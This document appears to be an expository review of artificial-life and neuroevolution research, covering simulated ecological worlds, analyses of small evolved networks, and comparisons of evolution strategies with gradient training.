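Yaeger and colleagues explain this by saying that the creatures had evolved a way of life that was good enough. The first creatures would have died out if they had not changed, so selection favoured more complex brains. Once the population could sustain itself, most changes were harmful, so selection kept brains as they were. In three of the ten runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had appeared and spread.

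This result weakens the case that survival alone drives brains towards intelligence. Selecting directly for complexity did not help either. When the team used C as the fitness function, C rose to about 0.9, but the creatures spun on the spot, probably because spinning made what they saw more varied.

Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argued that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend. Yaeger and colleagues think this could be true of the whole tree of life even if selection controls complexity within each species, because the combined effect of many selection pressures in different directions can look random. Their simulated world had only one simple niche, so they could not test this in it. They expected richer worlds to produce more complex brains but had not yet tried them.

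### A world made of rivals

In 1996 Channon built a world that contained only creatures. They lived on a 20 by 20 grid whose opposite edges joined. Each creature's brain had five outputs, which let it mate with or kill the creature directly in front of it, turn left, turn right or step forward. Its only inputs were copies of the outputs of the creature in front.

Each brain grew from two neurons by rules in the genome. Each rule applied to neurons with a certain label and, in some cases, certain connections. It could delete a neuron or replace it with one or two new ones, which took over its connections. If several rules matched a neuron, the most specific one applied, so evolution could add exceptions without changing the general rule. Four rounds of growth produced up to 32 neurons. Channon stopped there because he found larger networks too hard to understand. All connections had the same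 strength. He left out lifetime learning so that nobody could attribute the results to it.

In a typical run, creatures bred at random until their genomes were long enough to hold a growth rule. Then some began to spin on the spot, mating with or killing whatever they met. Killers that evolved later also moved around. As the killers emptied the world, a creature without a neighbour received no input, so only random noise could make it act. A few times, Channon then saw some creatures evolve loops of neurons that excited each other, which kept their brains active in empty areas.

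Channon also suspected that some creatures recognised their own kind through spare outputs and avoided killing them, but their networks had too many connections for him to be sure. The runs usually ended with efficient killers destroying almost all the other creatures and then dying themselves. The few survivors had no neuron for moving, so they could never meet and evolve further. Channon called the project a "probable success", but his evidence was mostly what he saw on the screen, which seems too weak to support that judgement for anything beyond the simplest behaviours.

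He continued the work with Robert Damper at the University of Southampton. In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* (1998), Channon and Damper argued that systems beyond people's ability to design would need long-term evolution in which new behaviours keep appearing. In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (2000), they put simple creatures with neural networks into a world intended to meet this requirement, and traced the creatures' behaviours to the neurons involved. In one case, the collective behaviour of one species made life harder for another, which then evolved a way to overcome it. This was a small example of what the case against fitness functions predicts, because both the problem and its solution arose through evolution.

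### Sixty thousand agents

These early worlds held a few hundred creatures. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used modern graphics processors to evolve populations of more than 60,000 creatures, each with its own neural network. They call their set-up an ecological game. Like other formal models of games, it defines the agents, the states of the world, the available actions and the rules by which one state leads to the next. Instead of a reward, it has a function that records which agents are alive and who their parents were.

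The world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, and agents need three resources:

- **Water** flows downhill and collects in seas and lakes. Each action uses some, which returns to the landscape.
- **Energy** grows slowly on any biomass lying on the ground, and actions use it up.
- **Biomass** is the material of which agents consist. The total never changes, and an agent must collect enough extra to make a child.

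An agent can rest, turn either way, step forward, eat any of the resources, attack the squares in front of it or reproduce. Each agent has one parent and inherits that parent's weights, with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.03) added to each weight. Agents that run short of a resource soon lose health, and all agents eventually die of old age, dropping whatever they were carrying.

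Every agent senses its own condition and the resources on its square. Some also have a compass, and some can see the 7 by 7 grid of squares around them. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. Most runs lasted 2 million steps, and the largest took 10 to 14 hours on one processor.

#### The compass and the beach

In one set of runs, the world was a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents kept wandering out of the sea, failed to find their way back and died on land. Their bodies moved biomass from the sea to the land until the sea could no longer support a population. In a typical run without a compass, on a 256 by 256 grid, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

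When agents had a compass, some began to walk inland, eat the biomass that earlier generations had left there and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and say it has started if the free biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran each combination four times.

| Grid size | Starting agents | Mined, compass | Died out, compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
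|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs is a small sample, so they ran another 192 on two of the grid sizes. Populations on the 128 grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512 grid, and mining began at about six times the rate on the 512 grid. A compass increased the rate at which mining began by a factor of about 35.

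Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world does better only because it amounts to many small worlds running at once. They compared four runs on the 512 grid with 16 on the 256 grid and 64 on the 128 grid, which gives the same total area and the same number of starting agents. Mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. The size of each world therefore mattered even when total area and starting agents were equal. A larger population can survive early bad luck, and a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves time for other solutions to develop.

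The 10 per cent threshold makes the results from the large worlds look slightly better than they are. Miners removed about 14 per cent of the biomass on the largest beaches and about 82 per cent on the smallest, although the large beaches also stretched much further from the water.

#### Vision

In an ocean world where agents could attack each other, populations that could see were much larger than blind ones. On the 512 grid, they averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind populations. Sighted agents spent 53 per cent of their actions eating, compared with 40 per cent for blind agents, and moved less. On the largest grid, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents and blind ones about 23,000.

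Sighted agents attacked in 1.5 per cent of their actions on the 512 grid and killed 0.75 agents per attack. Blind agents attacked three times as often and killed half as many agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the sighted agents had evolved specialised predation, but the evidence for this is weaker than for better foraging. On the 128 grid, blind agents killed more per attack than sighted ones, 0.85 compared with 0.78. Blind agents tended to crowd into corners, where a single attack can hit several neighbours, so a high kill rate does not necessarily indicate skill.

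Agents gained almost no benefit from seeing further than the 7 by 7 squares. This may be because their networks have no memory, so an agent forgets a distant object as soon as it turns away.

#### How brain-like the agents are

Without memory, an agent's choices depend only on its current sensor readings and some built-in randomness. It also does not learn, because its weights stay fixed from birth to death. Networks with no loops, plasticity or growth are far from brain-like, and PolyWorld's creatures came closer in 1994. Populations have grown about 200-fold since then, but neuron counts per brain are still in the low hundreds.

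These runs also used far less computation than natural evolution. If each decision takes two operations per parameter, all the brains in the largest run performed about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animal nervous systems, 10⁴¹ operations, is about 20 trillion trillion times as large. So these results are very weak evidence of what a much longer or larger run could produce.

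The project's leader, Aaron Walsman, wants to know what a world and its agents must have before a given behaviour will evolve, according to *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article published in March 2026 by the Kempner Institute at Harvard, where the team works. He is not trying to find a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term. His team is working on spreading a single world across several processors, and he hopes that larger worlds will produce behaviour like that of octopuses or birds. He doesn't know whether this would take an enormous world or "a relatively small but well-designed environment".

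### The criterion moves into the world

The main weakness in the claim that small simulated worlds avoid specifying intelligence is that, if such a world has to be well designed, somebody has to know what to put in it. Bejjani and colleagues did not score agents on navigation, but they put food and water in different places and gave some agents a compass, so agents that could navigate had more offspring.

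In their own tests, changing a number in the rules of the world altered what evolved, much as changing a fitness function would. Mining evolved reliably on the 256 grid only if energy grew on biomass fast enough. Halving the damage from an attack made attacks much rarer, and the agents spent more time looking for food.

Experimenters also change the rules when they dislike the results. Yaeger's cannibals were most common when newborn creatures got their energy without taking it from their parents, and appeared only occasionally after he made the parents supply it. Channon changed the order in which his program processed the creatures, because under a simpler order some behaviours took over and kept more interesting ones from evolving. Both changes were sensible, but a person who adjusts a world until its inhabitants become interesting is acting as a judge and has to recognise the early signs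 of intelligence, just as a breeder would.

Even in a well-chosen world, evolution favors traits that use little energy and are just good enough for survival. The joggers needed no eyesight, and every extra neuron in PolyWorld used more energy. Making survival harder does not reliably solve this, because the population may die out before it adapts. Bejjani and colleagues tested agents with compasses in other landscapes. On an island, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, mining evolved in all four runs. Around a lake, no such simple rule works, and two of the four populations died out within 45,000 steps. A world has to be hard enough for a new ability to be useful but easy enough for creatures without it to survive, and nobody knows how to keep it in that range until intelligence evolves.

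A simulated world can reward abilities that its designer did not foresee. Much of the food that the miners gathered was on land because earlier generations had died there, accidentally creating the opportunity. Channon did not plan the self-exciting loops, which became useful only after killers had emptied the world. Planning for an ability doesn't guarantee that it will evolve. Yaeger gave his creatures inherited colours so that a harmless species could evolve to look like a dangerous one, but he had seen no mimicry by the time he wrote.

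This reply shows that a simulated world is more than a hidden fitness function, because its inhabitants change what counts as success. But the unforeseen abilities all came from combinations of sensors, actions and neurons that people had supplied. Yaeger's creatures could not have evolved a sense of smell unless he had programmed one. Likewise, agents whose networks cannot store anything will not evolve an internal memory, however useful it would be. So a designer has to provide everything intelligence requires, but doesn't need to know what intelligence is.

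### Measuring whether evolution keeps inventing

When a simulated world has no stated goal, researchers need another way to judge progress. They often ask whether evolution is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new adaptations. Counting new genes would not answer this, because mutation constantly creates new genes and most of them are useless.

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and his colleagues developed a measure called evolutionary activity. Each gene, or other inherited component, has a counter that goes up for as long as the gene remains in the population. The researchers then run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation in which births and deaths happen at the same times but to random individuals. If no gene in the shadow lasts more than 300 steps, for example, a gene that lasts 2,000 steps in the real run has probably survived because it is useful. Evolution is still producing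 useful new genes if they keep appearing, and has levelled off if only the old ones remain. Yaeger and colleagues based their test for drift on an idea similar to the neutral shadow.

Bedau's group found increasing and accelerating activity in biological data. Yaeger noted in *How Evolution Guides Complexity* (2009) that Channon was the first to observe this in an artificial system, in 2001. The result is notable for such a simple world, but the measure shows only that genes persist, not what they do. Two species could keep evolving new ways to kill and avoid each other without either becoming more intelligent.

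Channon later studied complexity in Geb, his simulated world, and in 2019 published *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*. "Indefinitely scalable" means that complexity keeps rising as the system gets larger. This is weaker than endless growth in a world of fixed size, but it fits the finding that larger worlds helped Bejjani's agents.

Researchers can also use Yaeger's measure of neural complexity to detect when something new has evolved. Yaeger (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, recalled earlier results in which growth in complexity coincided with periods when creatures were adapting their behaviour. Researchers need to compare the measurements with those from random drift, though, because random breeding eventually gave PolyWorld's creatures more complex brains than selection did.

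Most of the runs with a full reported history have levelled off. Seven of the ten PolyWorld runs with selection stayed at about the same complexity once the agents had found a workable way to live. On the beaches, every population with compasses that ever mined had started within 150,000 steps, less than a tenth of the full run. Bejjani and colleagues tracked only the behaviours they had chosen to count, including mining, eating and killing, so they could have missed subtler inventions. But when biomass built up again at the two ends of one of their largest beaches, groups of agents evolved mining a second time, so the change had not required a new solution.

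## What taking evolved networks apart has shown

No simulated world has produced anything close to general intelligence, so nobody can yet test whether taking an evolved mind apart would explain intelligence. But researchers have taken apart many smaller evolved networks, and their results give some idea of what we could learn from such a study.

Taking evolved networks apart could teach us how one particular network works, which conditions cause a feature such as memory to evolve, or what intelligence is in general. People who want to evolve intelligence first and study it afterwards usually hope to learn what intelligence is in general, but nearly all the experiments so far concern single networks or the conditions for particular features. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* makes a similar distinction, arguing that cognitive science has tools for studying how cognitive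 agents work but hasn't sufficiently addressed what makes something cognitive.

### How one network tells circles from diamonds

Randall Beer, who had evolved the six-legged walkers with John Gallagher, proposed studying "minimally cognitive behaviour", the simplest behaviour that raises real questions about cognition. His most thorough analysis, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), examined a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds.

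The agent slides left and right while one object at a time falls towards it. Seven rays measure the distance to the object, and each feeds one sensory neuron. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to each other and drive two motor neurons, making 14 neurons in total. The fitness function rewarded the agent for ending up close to circles and far from diamonds.

Beer ran 14 evolutionary experiments with small variations, and seven produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent took 80 generations to evolve and scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random drops. It moved until the object was in the centre of its view, then swept back and forth beneath it. If the object was a circle, the sweeps got smaller until the agent stopped underneath, and if it was a diamond, the agent moved away.

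Beer first tested the agent as a psychologist might test an animal. He showed it shapes halfway between a circle and a diamond, added and removed corners, and swapped one object for the other in mid-fall. The agent judged objects mainly by width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and it usually switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. A swap could change the outcome until very late in the fall, so the agent had no single moment of decision.

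He then looked for the mechanism by calculating, for each point in the agent's view, how the agent would eventually move if an object stayed there. The resulting map had areas where the agent would move towards the object, areas where it would move away, and a central zone where it would stop.

In a real trial, the object keeps falling and the neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots the object and swings back. With a circle, the agent eventually enters the central zone with too little "neuronal inertia" (Beer's term) to leave again. A diamond is wider, so its avoidance areas are larger and push the agent away before it can get stuck.

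Beer tested predictions based on this explanation. He predicted that objects even wider than the diamonds would shift the map further, so that the agent would mistakenly catch objects in two more ranges of width. It did, at close to the widths he had calculated. He also traced the final stop to a connection through which one interneuron silences another. When he cut that connection just as a circle entered the central zone, the agent overshot and avoided the circle, as predicted.

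Few explanations of any behaviour are this complete, but this one took 35 journal pages for a network of 14 neurons. Beer found the pattern partly by plotting different combinations of three of the system's 16 variables, which would be much harder with thousands of variables. His analysis also covers only one agent, and another run might have evolved a different mechanism. He and his colleagues had already compared many successful walking circuits, but in 2003 they had not yet done the same for the agents that sorted shapes.

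### Conditions that cause a feature to evolve

To find out why a network evolved its structure, experimenters repeat evolution under different conditions and compare the results, because they cannot learn this from a single network.

#### The cost of connections

In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson investigated why brains are modular, meaning that their neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Their networks received an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both sides contained an object.

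Selection rewarded only correct answers in half of the runs, and in the other half it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

They measured modularity as

Q = share of connections that lie inside modules − share expected by chance

The median Q was 0.18 without the cost and 0.42 with it. If a network divides into two equal halves, about half of its connections would fall inside them by chance, so a Q of 0.18 means that 68 per cent of connections stay inside a half, and a Q of 0.42 means that 92 per cent do. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 per cent of runs with the cost and in none without it. The networks that evolved with the cost also did slightly better at the task and adapted faster when it changed.

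This is strong evidence that a connection cost can produce modules, because nothing else differed between the two conditions. But the task divides into a left and a right half, which separate modules can handle. Modular networks can also evolve without a connection cost, as Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 by repeatedly switching between tasks that shared subproblems. The experiments don't settle which of the two causes shaped real brains.

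#### Which properties of a network help evolution

Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), at Michigan State University, tested a wider range of properties in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*. They evolved Markov Brains, networks of on-off neurons joined by logic gates that can also evolve, to see whether rewarding a general property of the network, in addition to its performance, would help evolution find better solutions.

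In one task, which resembled Beer's, an agent with four sensors had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fell diagonally. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), which used a similar set-up, explains that three of the eight possible sensor states do not show whether the falling block is small or large. The agent therefore has to remember earlier readings. In the other task, a network with no source of randomness had to produce a sequence of zeros and ones that was as unpredictable as possible.

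Fitness was

1.1^performance × (measure ÷ its maximum + 1)

In the block task, each extra correct response raised fitness by 10 per cent. The maximum value of the added measure doubled a network's fitness compared with a value of zero, about the same gain as responding correctly to seven more of the 80 blocks. Each condition had 128 runs of 10,000 generations.

| Property rewarded | What it measures | Catching blocks | Random sequence |
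|---|---|---|---|
| Genome length | Room for genes that add connections | helped | helped |
| Diameter | Longest of the shortest routes between two neurons | helped | helped |
| Integrated information | Processing by the whole network beyond that of its separate neurons | helped | helped |
| Representation | What internal states reveal about the world beyond the current sensor readings | helped | does not apply |
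| Sparseness | How few of the possible connections exist | helped | hindered |
| Density | How many of the possible connections exist | hindered | helped |
| Predictive information (two versions) | How well sensor readings predict the next readings or actions | hindered | hindered |

Schossau and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the best number of connections depends on the task. Their concluding section is less careful and describes density as generally helpful, even though rewarding density made the block-catchers worse. The study doesn't contradict the 2013 experiment, which measured modules rather than sparseness, but it is a reason not to assume that fewer connections are better for every task.

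They also tried selecting for each property without rewarding performance. In the random-sequence task, this gave almost no improvement, except a very small one with integrated information. PolyWorld's creatures had spun on the spot when Yaeger's team selected them only for neural complexity. These properties may help an evolving network, but none can replace selecting for intelligence.

#### Evolving a better starting point for learning

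Other experiments test how evolution affects learning. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved the starting weights of networks that then learned by gradient descent. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. A network's fitness depended on its performance after training, but its children inherited its pre-training weights, with small random changes.

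In the main test, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Without evolution, a network needed 1,597 rounds of training to reach the target. After 4,000 generations, a newborn network needed 148, although it still performed badly before training. Ordinary networks first learned to separate plants from animals and only later birds from fish, whereas the evolved ones learned distinctions at every level at about the same time.

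The speed-up is large, but it doesn't count the training done during evolution. If the population stayed at 100 networks, each training for 100 rounds per generation, evolution used 40 million rounds to save each later network about 1,450. It would reduce the total amount of training only after about 28,000 networks had used the result. That might be worthwhile for a species with millions of members, but not for someone who wants one trained network.

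Selection may also not explain all of the improvement. Each generation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Over 4,000 generations, this noise alone would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks that start with very small weights often learn slowly at first, so larger weights alone might explain part of the improvement. A run with mutation but no selection would show whether they do, but Midler and Pan Vazquez do not report one. They measured the speed-up only on the task that the networks' ancestors had been selected to learn, so it is not evidence of a general ability to learn.

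#### From evolved networks to real brains

In a 2025 review in *Science*, Miikkulainen claims more broadly that such experiments can explain why biological circuits have the form they do. He mentions modules and command neurons in his summary for Cognizant. Command neurons switch an animal from one kind of behaviour to another, and biologists have found them in a wide range of species.

The best-known example of an evolved command neuron comes from Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin's experiments of 2001. Their agents searched an arena for food, and a single neuron evolved to switch the network between modes of behaviour. This neuron responded to the agents' position if they could sense it, and otherwise relied on a short-term memory that had also evolved. Both the command neuron and the memory evolved without being specified, and the same structure appeared in several versions of the experiment.

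This is good evidence that command neurons are a useful solution for small foraging agents. Drawing conclusions about real animals is harder, because an experiment can show that a condition produces a feature in a model, but not that it did so in an animal's ancestors. To test this in animals, biologists would need to check whether species that faced the condition more strongly also have more of the feature.

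### Two ways to draw a skull

Clean internal structure could make an evolved network easier to understand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compared networks from Picbreeder, where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it at every point draws the whole picture. The output of a single hidden neuron at every point also forms a picture, so Kumar and colleagues could see everything that each neuron contributed. They took the evolved networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder and rebuilt each one in ordinary layers. For each, they also trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, until it drew nearly the same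 image.

The two networks produced matching pictures but differed internally. In the evolved skull network, many neurons showed recognisable parts or regularities, such as the symmetry of the face. Changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patches, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that made no sense.

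Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent share neurons, so changing one changes the others. They suggest that large AI models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at generalising, being creative and continuing to learn.

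The comparison shows convincingly that two networks with the same output can differ greatly inside, but its small scale limits what we can conclude about large models. Each network draws only one picture, so the trained network did not need to learn how a mouth moves. A model trained on millions of faces has to handle many different mouths, which may lead it to develop a more orderly structure. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis.

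The comparison also changes several things at once. The Picbreeder networks came from mutation instead of gradients, but they also started small and grew gradually, and they produced many other pictures on the way while human visitors chose which versions survived. Any of these differences could explain their tidy structure. Mutation and selection alone probably do not, since none of the networks that Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved without a connection cost separated the two sides of the image. Beer also found nothing in his evolved agent as tidy as a neuron for circles. Experimenters who want to understand the networks they evolve may therefore have to choose conditions that favour understandable ones.

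### Full access without understanding

Even a complete record of a network might not be enough to explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried common neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which powered several early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. They could record every transistor at every moment, which neuroscientists can't do with every neuron in a brain.

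In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling some others stopped only one game. A researcher who got the last result with a brain cell might conclude that the cell was specific to Donkey Kong, but the transistor performs a basic operation that the other games can do without. Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations with the brightness of the screen and for patterns in the chip's overall activity. They found plenty of structure, but their methods did not reveal how the chip processes information, which engineers can describe in terms of registers, adders and other parts.

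This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to evolve intelligence first and understand it afterwards. The chip has 250 times as many transistors as Beer's agent has neurons, but it is tiny compared with a brain, and people designed it in an orderly way. Researchers have had similar trouble with evolved networks. De Garis's team could not explain its best CAM-Brain module, and Channon limited his networks to 32 neurons because he found larger ones too hard to understand. However, Jonas and Kording tested the usual methods of the time, and better ones may exist.

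Evolution experiments can provide information that the chip study lacked, because an experimenter can rerun evolution from the same start, change one condition at a time, and keep every ancestor. Schossau and colleagues repeated each condition 128 times, changed only the property that selection rewarded, and reconstructed the successful agents' line of descent.

An experiment with self-copying computer programs shows why it helps to study an evolved program's ancestors as well as the finished program. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, wanted programs to evolve a logical operation that checks whether two inputs are the same. When simpler operations also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved it. When only the final operation earned a reward, none did. For one successful program, the researchers needed the record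 of its ancestors to discover that the mutation just before the breakthrough had been harmful at the time, even though the new ability did not work without it.

A network's ancestry can also help explain how an ability works. If a child has an ability that its parent lacks, and the two differ by one mutation, comparing them leaves researchers with much less to explain. This works best when the ability appears suddenly in a small network. When an ability builds up over thousands of small changes, researchers have a complete record of them but still have to find the important ones.

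Replays and complete ancestries help researchers explain why a feature evolved more than how a large network works, so they answer only part of Jonas and Kording's objection. These methods are also not unique to evolution, since developers who use gradient training can save a network at every stage, change the data and train it again.

### What intelligence is in general

Researchers have learned how some very small evolved networks work. They have also identified a few conditions that cause particular features to evolve, at least in simple tasks. They have not learned what intelligence is in general, partly because none of the networks they took apart was intelligent in the ordinary sense.

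Even two groups that studied nearly the same task disagreed about what they had found. Beer saw no sign that his agent contained a representation of a circle, a corner or a width. Its neurons were active at many points in both circle and diamond trials, and the effect of their activity depended on the object's position and on what had just happened. He called this "wise dynamics" and doubted that "representation" was a useful word for it.

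Schossau's group treats representation as something to measure:

R = I(E : M | S)

Here E is the state of the world, M is the state of the agent's internal neurons, and S is the current sensor readings. R is the information that M provides about E beyond what S provides. For example, if a sensor reading fits a block moving left or right equally well, and an internal neuron records which way the block is moving, R is 1 bit. Schossau and colleagues write that R rises when agents evolve for tasks that require knowledge of the world, and that agents without this information fall short of the best performance.

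These findings do not conflict, because "representation" means something different in each. Beer had already objected to calling any internal state that correlates with the world a representation, since almost every physical system has such states. He later took a more relaxed view. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, he describes information theory and the mathematics of changing systems as different lenses for looking at the same system. In 2015 he and Paul Williams applied both to evolved agents that sorted objects, and according to *Counting with Cilia*, they concluded that the two descriptions were often consistent and complementary. That seems sensible, but it means that people must still decide which concepts to use, even after dissecting a network completely. According to Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*,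 the roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar worry at a 2021 workshop, where he doubted whether computation is the right way to think about intelligence at all.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark praises Beer's analysis but questions whether the agent can teach much about minds. He points out that a child playing the same game could move the wrong way and know at once that it was a mistake, so her judgement can differ from her action. Beer's agent has no judgement separate from its movements, so Clark suspects that the model leaves out something important about cognition, possibly connected with language. His objection is fair, but it applies to this agent rather than to the method. An evolved agent that could recognise its own mistakes would be a good subject for the same kind of analysis.

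Small agents can still provide counterexamples that correct general beliefs about what a behaviour requires, though this is a modest gain in knowledge. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that simple systems like these can expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations, and that Beer's models can be real explanations. If 14 neurons can sort shapes without a detector for either shape, we cannot assume that an animal that sorts shapes must have one.

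Beer's next projects suggest that positive knowledge will be harder to get. His group moved on to more complicated behaviour, in which an agent had to attend selectively to objects. Beer reports in *May We Have Your Attention* that they had to understand the structure of this task in detail before they could dissect an evolved agent. No such description exists for general intelligence. If researchers need one before they can interpret an evolved mind, they will have to do much of the theoretical work that evolution was supposed to spare them.

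## Direct comparisons of evolution with gradient training and human design

Evolution is less appealing as a way to avoid theory if people need a theory of intelligence before they can interpret an evolved mind. It could still be worth using if it builds better systems than other methods, or builds them with fewer resources. Researchers have tested this by running evolution and gradient training on the same tasks. The results depend heavily on how many trials evolution needs to find a direction of change that improves a network.

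### Why mutation is expensive in large networks

At any point in training, there is one direction in which a small change to the weights raises the score fastest. Backpropagation calculates that direction, while mutation picks one at random. For a small step of fixed length, the gain from a mutation is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the mutation points in the best direction, 0 means it is at right angles and gains nothing, and −1 means it points the opposite way.

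In a network with n weights, the cosine of the angle between a random change and the gradient is typically about 1/√n in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The squares of a direction's cosines with n perpendicular axes always add up to 1, and no axis is favoured when the direction is random, so each square averages 1/n. The typical cosine is 0.5 with four weights and 0.001 with a million.

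An evolution strategy does better by trying m random changes and combining them, weighted by how far each one's score is above or below the average. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the benefit. The useful parts of the changes reinforce each other, while the useless parts point in many directions and largely cancel. If the useful part of the combined change has length α, the useless part has a length of about α√(n/m). The cosine of the combined change is therefore about

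√(m/(m + n))

| Weights (n) | Trials (m) | Cosine with the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 0.00007 |

With a million weights and a thousand trials, an evolutionary step gains about 3 per cent of what a step of the same length in the best direction would gain. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation in each trial, so a thousand trials take about as much computation as 330 gradient calculations. Gradient training could use that computation to take 330 steps in the best direction, and would get roughly 10,000 times as far. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because gradient training also has to estimate the best direction, using a small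 sample of data.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely the two methods' update directions agree on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their evolution strategy eventually recognised 99 per cent of the digits, more than any previously published evolutionary method. Networks trained by backpropagation had reached that level in the 1990s.

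### When the calculation is too pessimistic

The formula treats every weight as if it had a separate effect, which is often not the case. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Feeding it every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. An evolution strategy behaves exactly as before if the experimenter halves the size of its mutations and steps. The difficulty depends on the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions that affect the score.

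In 2025, an evolution strategy improved language models with billions of weights using only 30 trials per step. By the formula, its steps were almost entirely useless movement. Dailey and colleagues calculate that a model with 7 billion weights moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the useful one. They explain why this does so little harm with a formula for the expected gain from one step:

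expected gain ≈ G − (α²/2m) × T

G is the gain from the useful part of the step, and α and m are the step size and number of trials as before. T is the total curvature, the sum of how sharply the score falls away in each direction. If the score falls away in all 7 billion directions, T is enormous and the useless movement ruins the model, but T is small when almost all of them are flat, and the model can then drift a long way without getting worse. Once the second term is negligible, more trials add almost nothing. In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step levelled off at around 30 trials.

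After the early stages of training in these tests, all 30 mutated copies usually solved fewer puzzles than the original model, yet combining them still improved it. Suppose the original solves 600 puzzles and the copies solve between 500 and 540. The useless part of each mutation lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, so the differences between the scores still show which directions are better. Combining the copies keeps this information and cancels most of the damage. The same thing happened with a network of 60,000 weights that started from random values and learned to read digits.

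An evolutionary algorithm that kept the original until a copy beat it would have stopped at this point. Smaller mutations produced more copies that beat the original, but they slowed training because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions.

Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent, but in their model only the part of each step that lies along the gradient is useful. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that if mutations shrink fast enough as networks grow, the average update of an evolution strategy converges on the gradient. The evolutionary method that works best on very large networks is thus the one most like gradient training. It maintains a single model and has no competing lineages, crossover or species.

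### Games and robots in 2017

Interest in these methods revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested an evolution strategy on 51 Atari games. They compared it with A3C, a leading gradient method for learning from rewards. The evolution strategy played a billion frames of each game, about three times as many as A3C, but the two used about the same amount of computation. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

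"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (2017) compared an evolution strategy with TRPO, a gradient method, on simulated robots and measured how much experience each needed to reach the same score. The evolution strategy needed about seven times as much as TRPO for a hopping robot and eight times as much for a two-legged walker, but less than a third as much for a swimmer. The evolution strategy's greatest strength was its speed on large clusters. It trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

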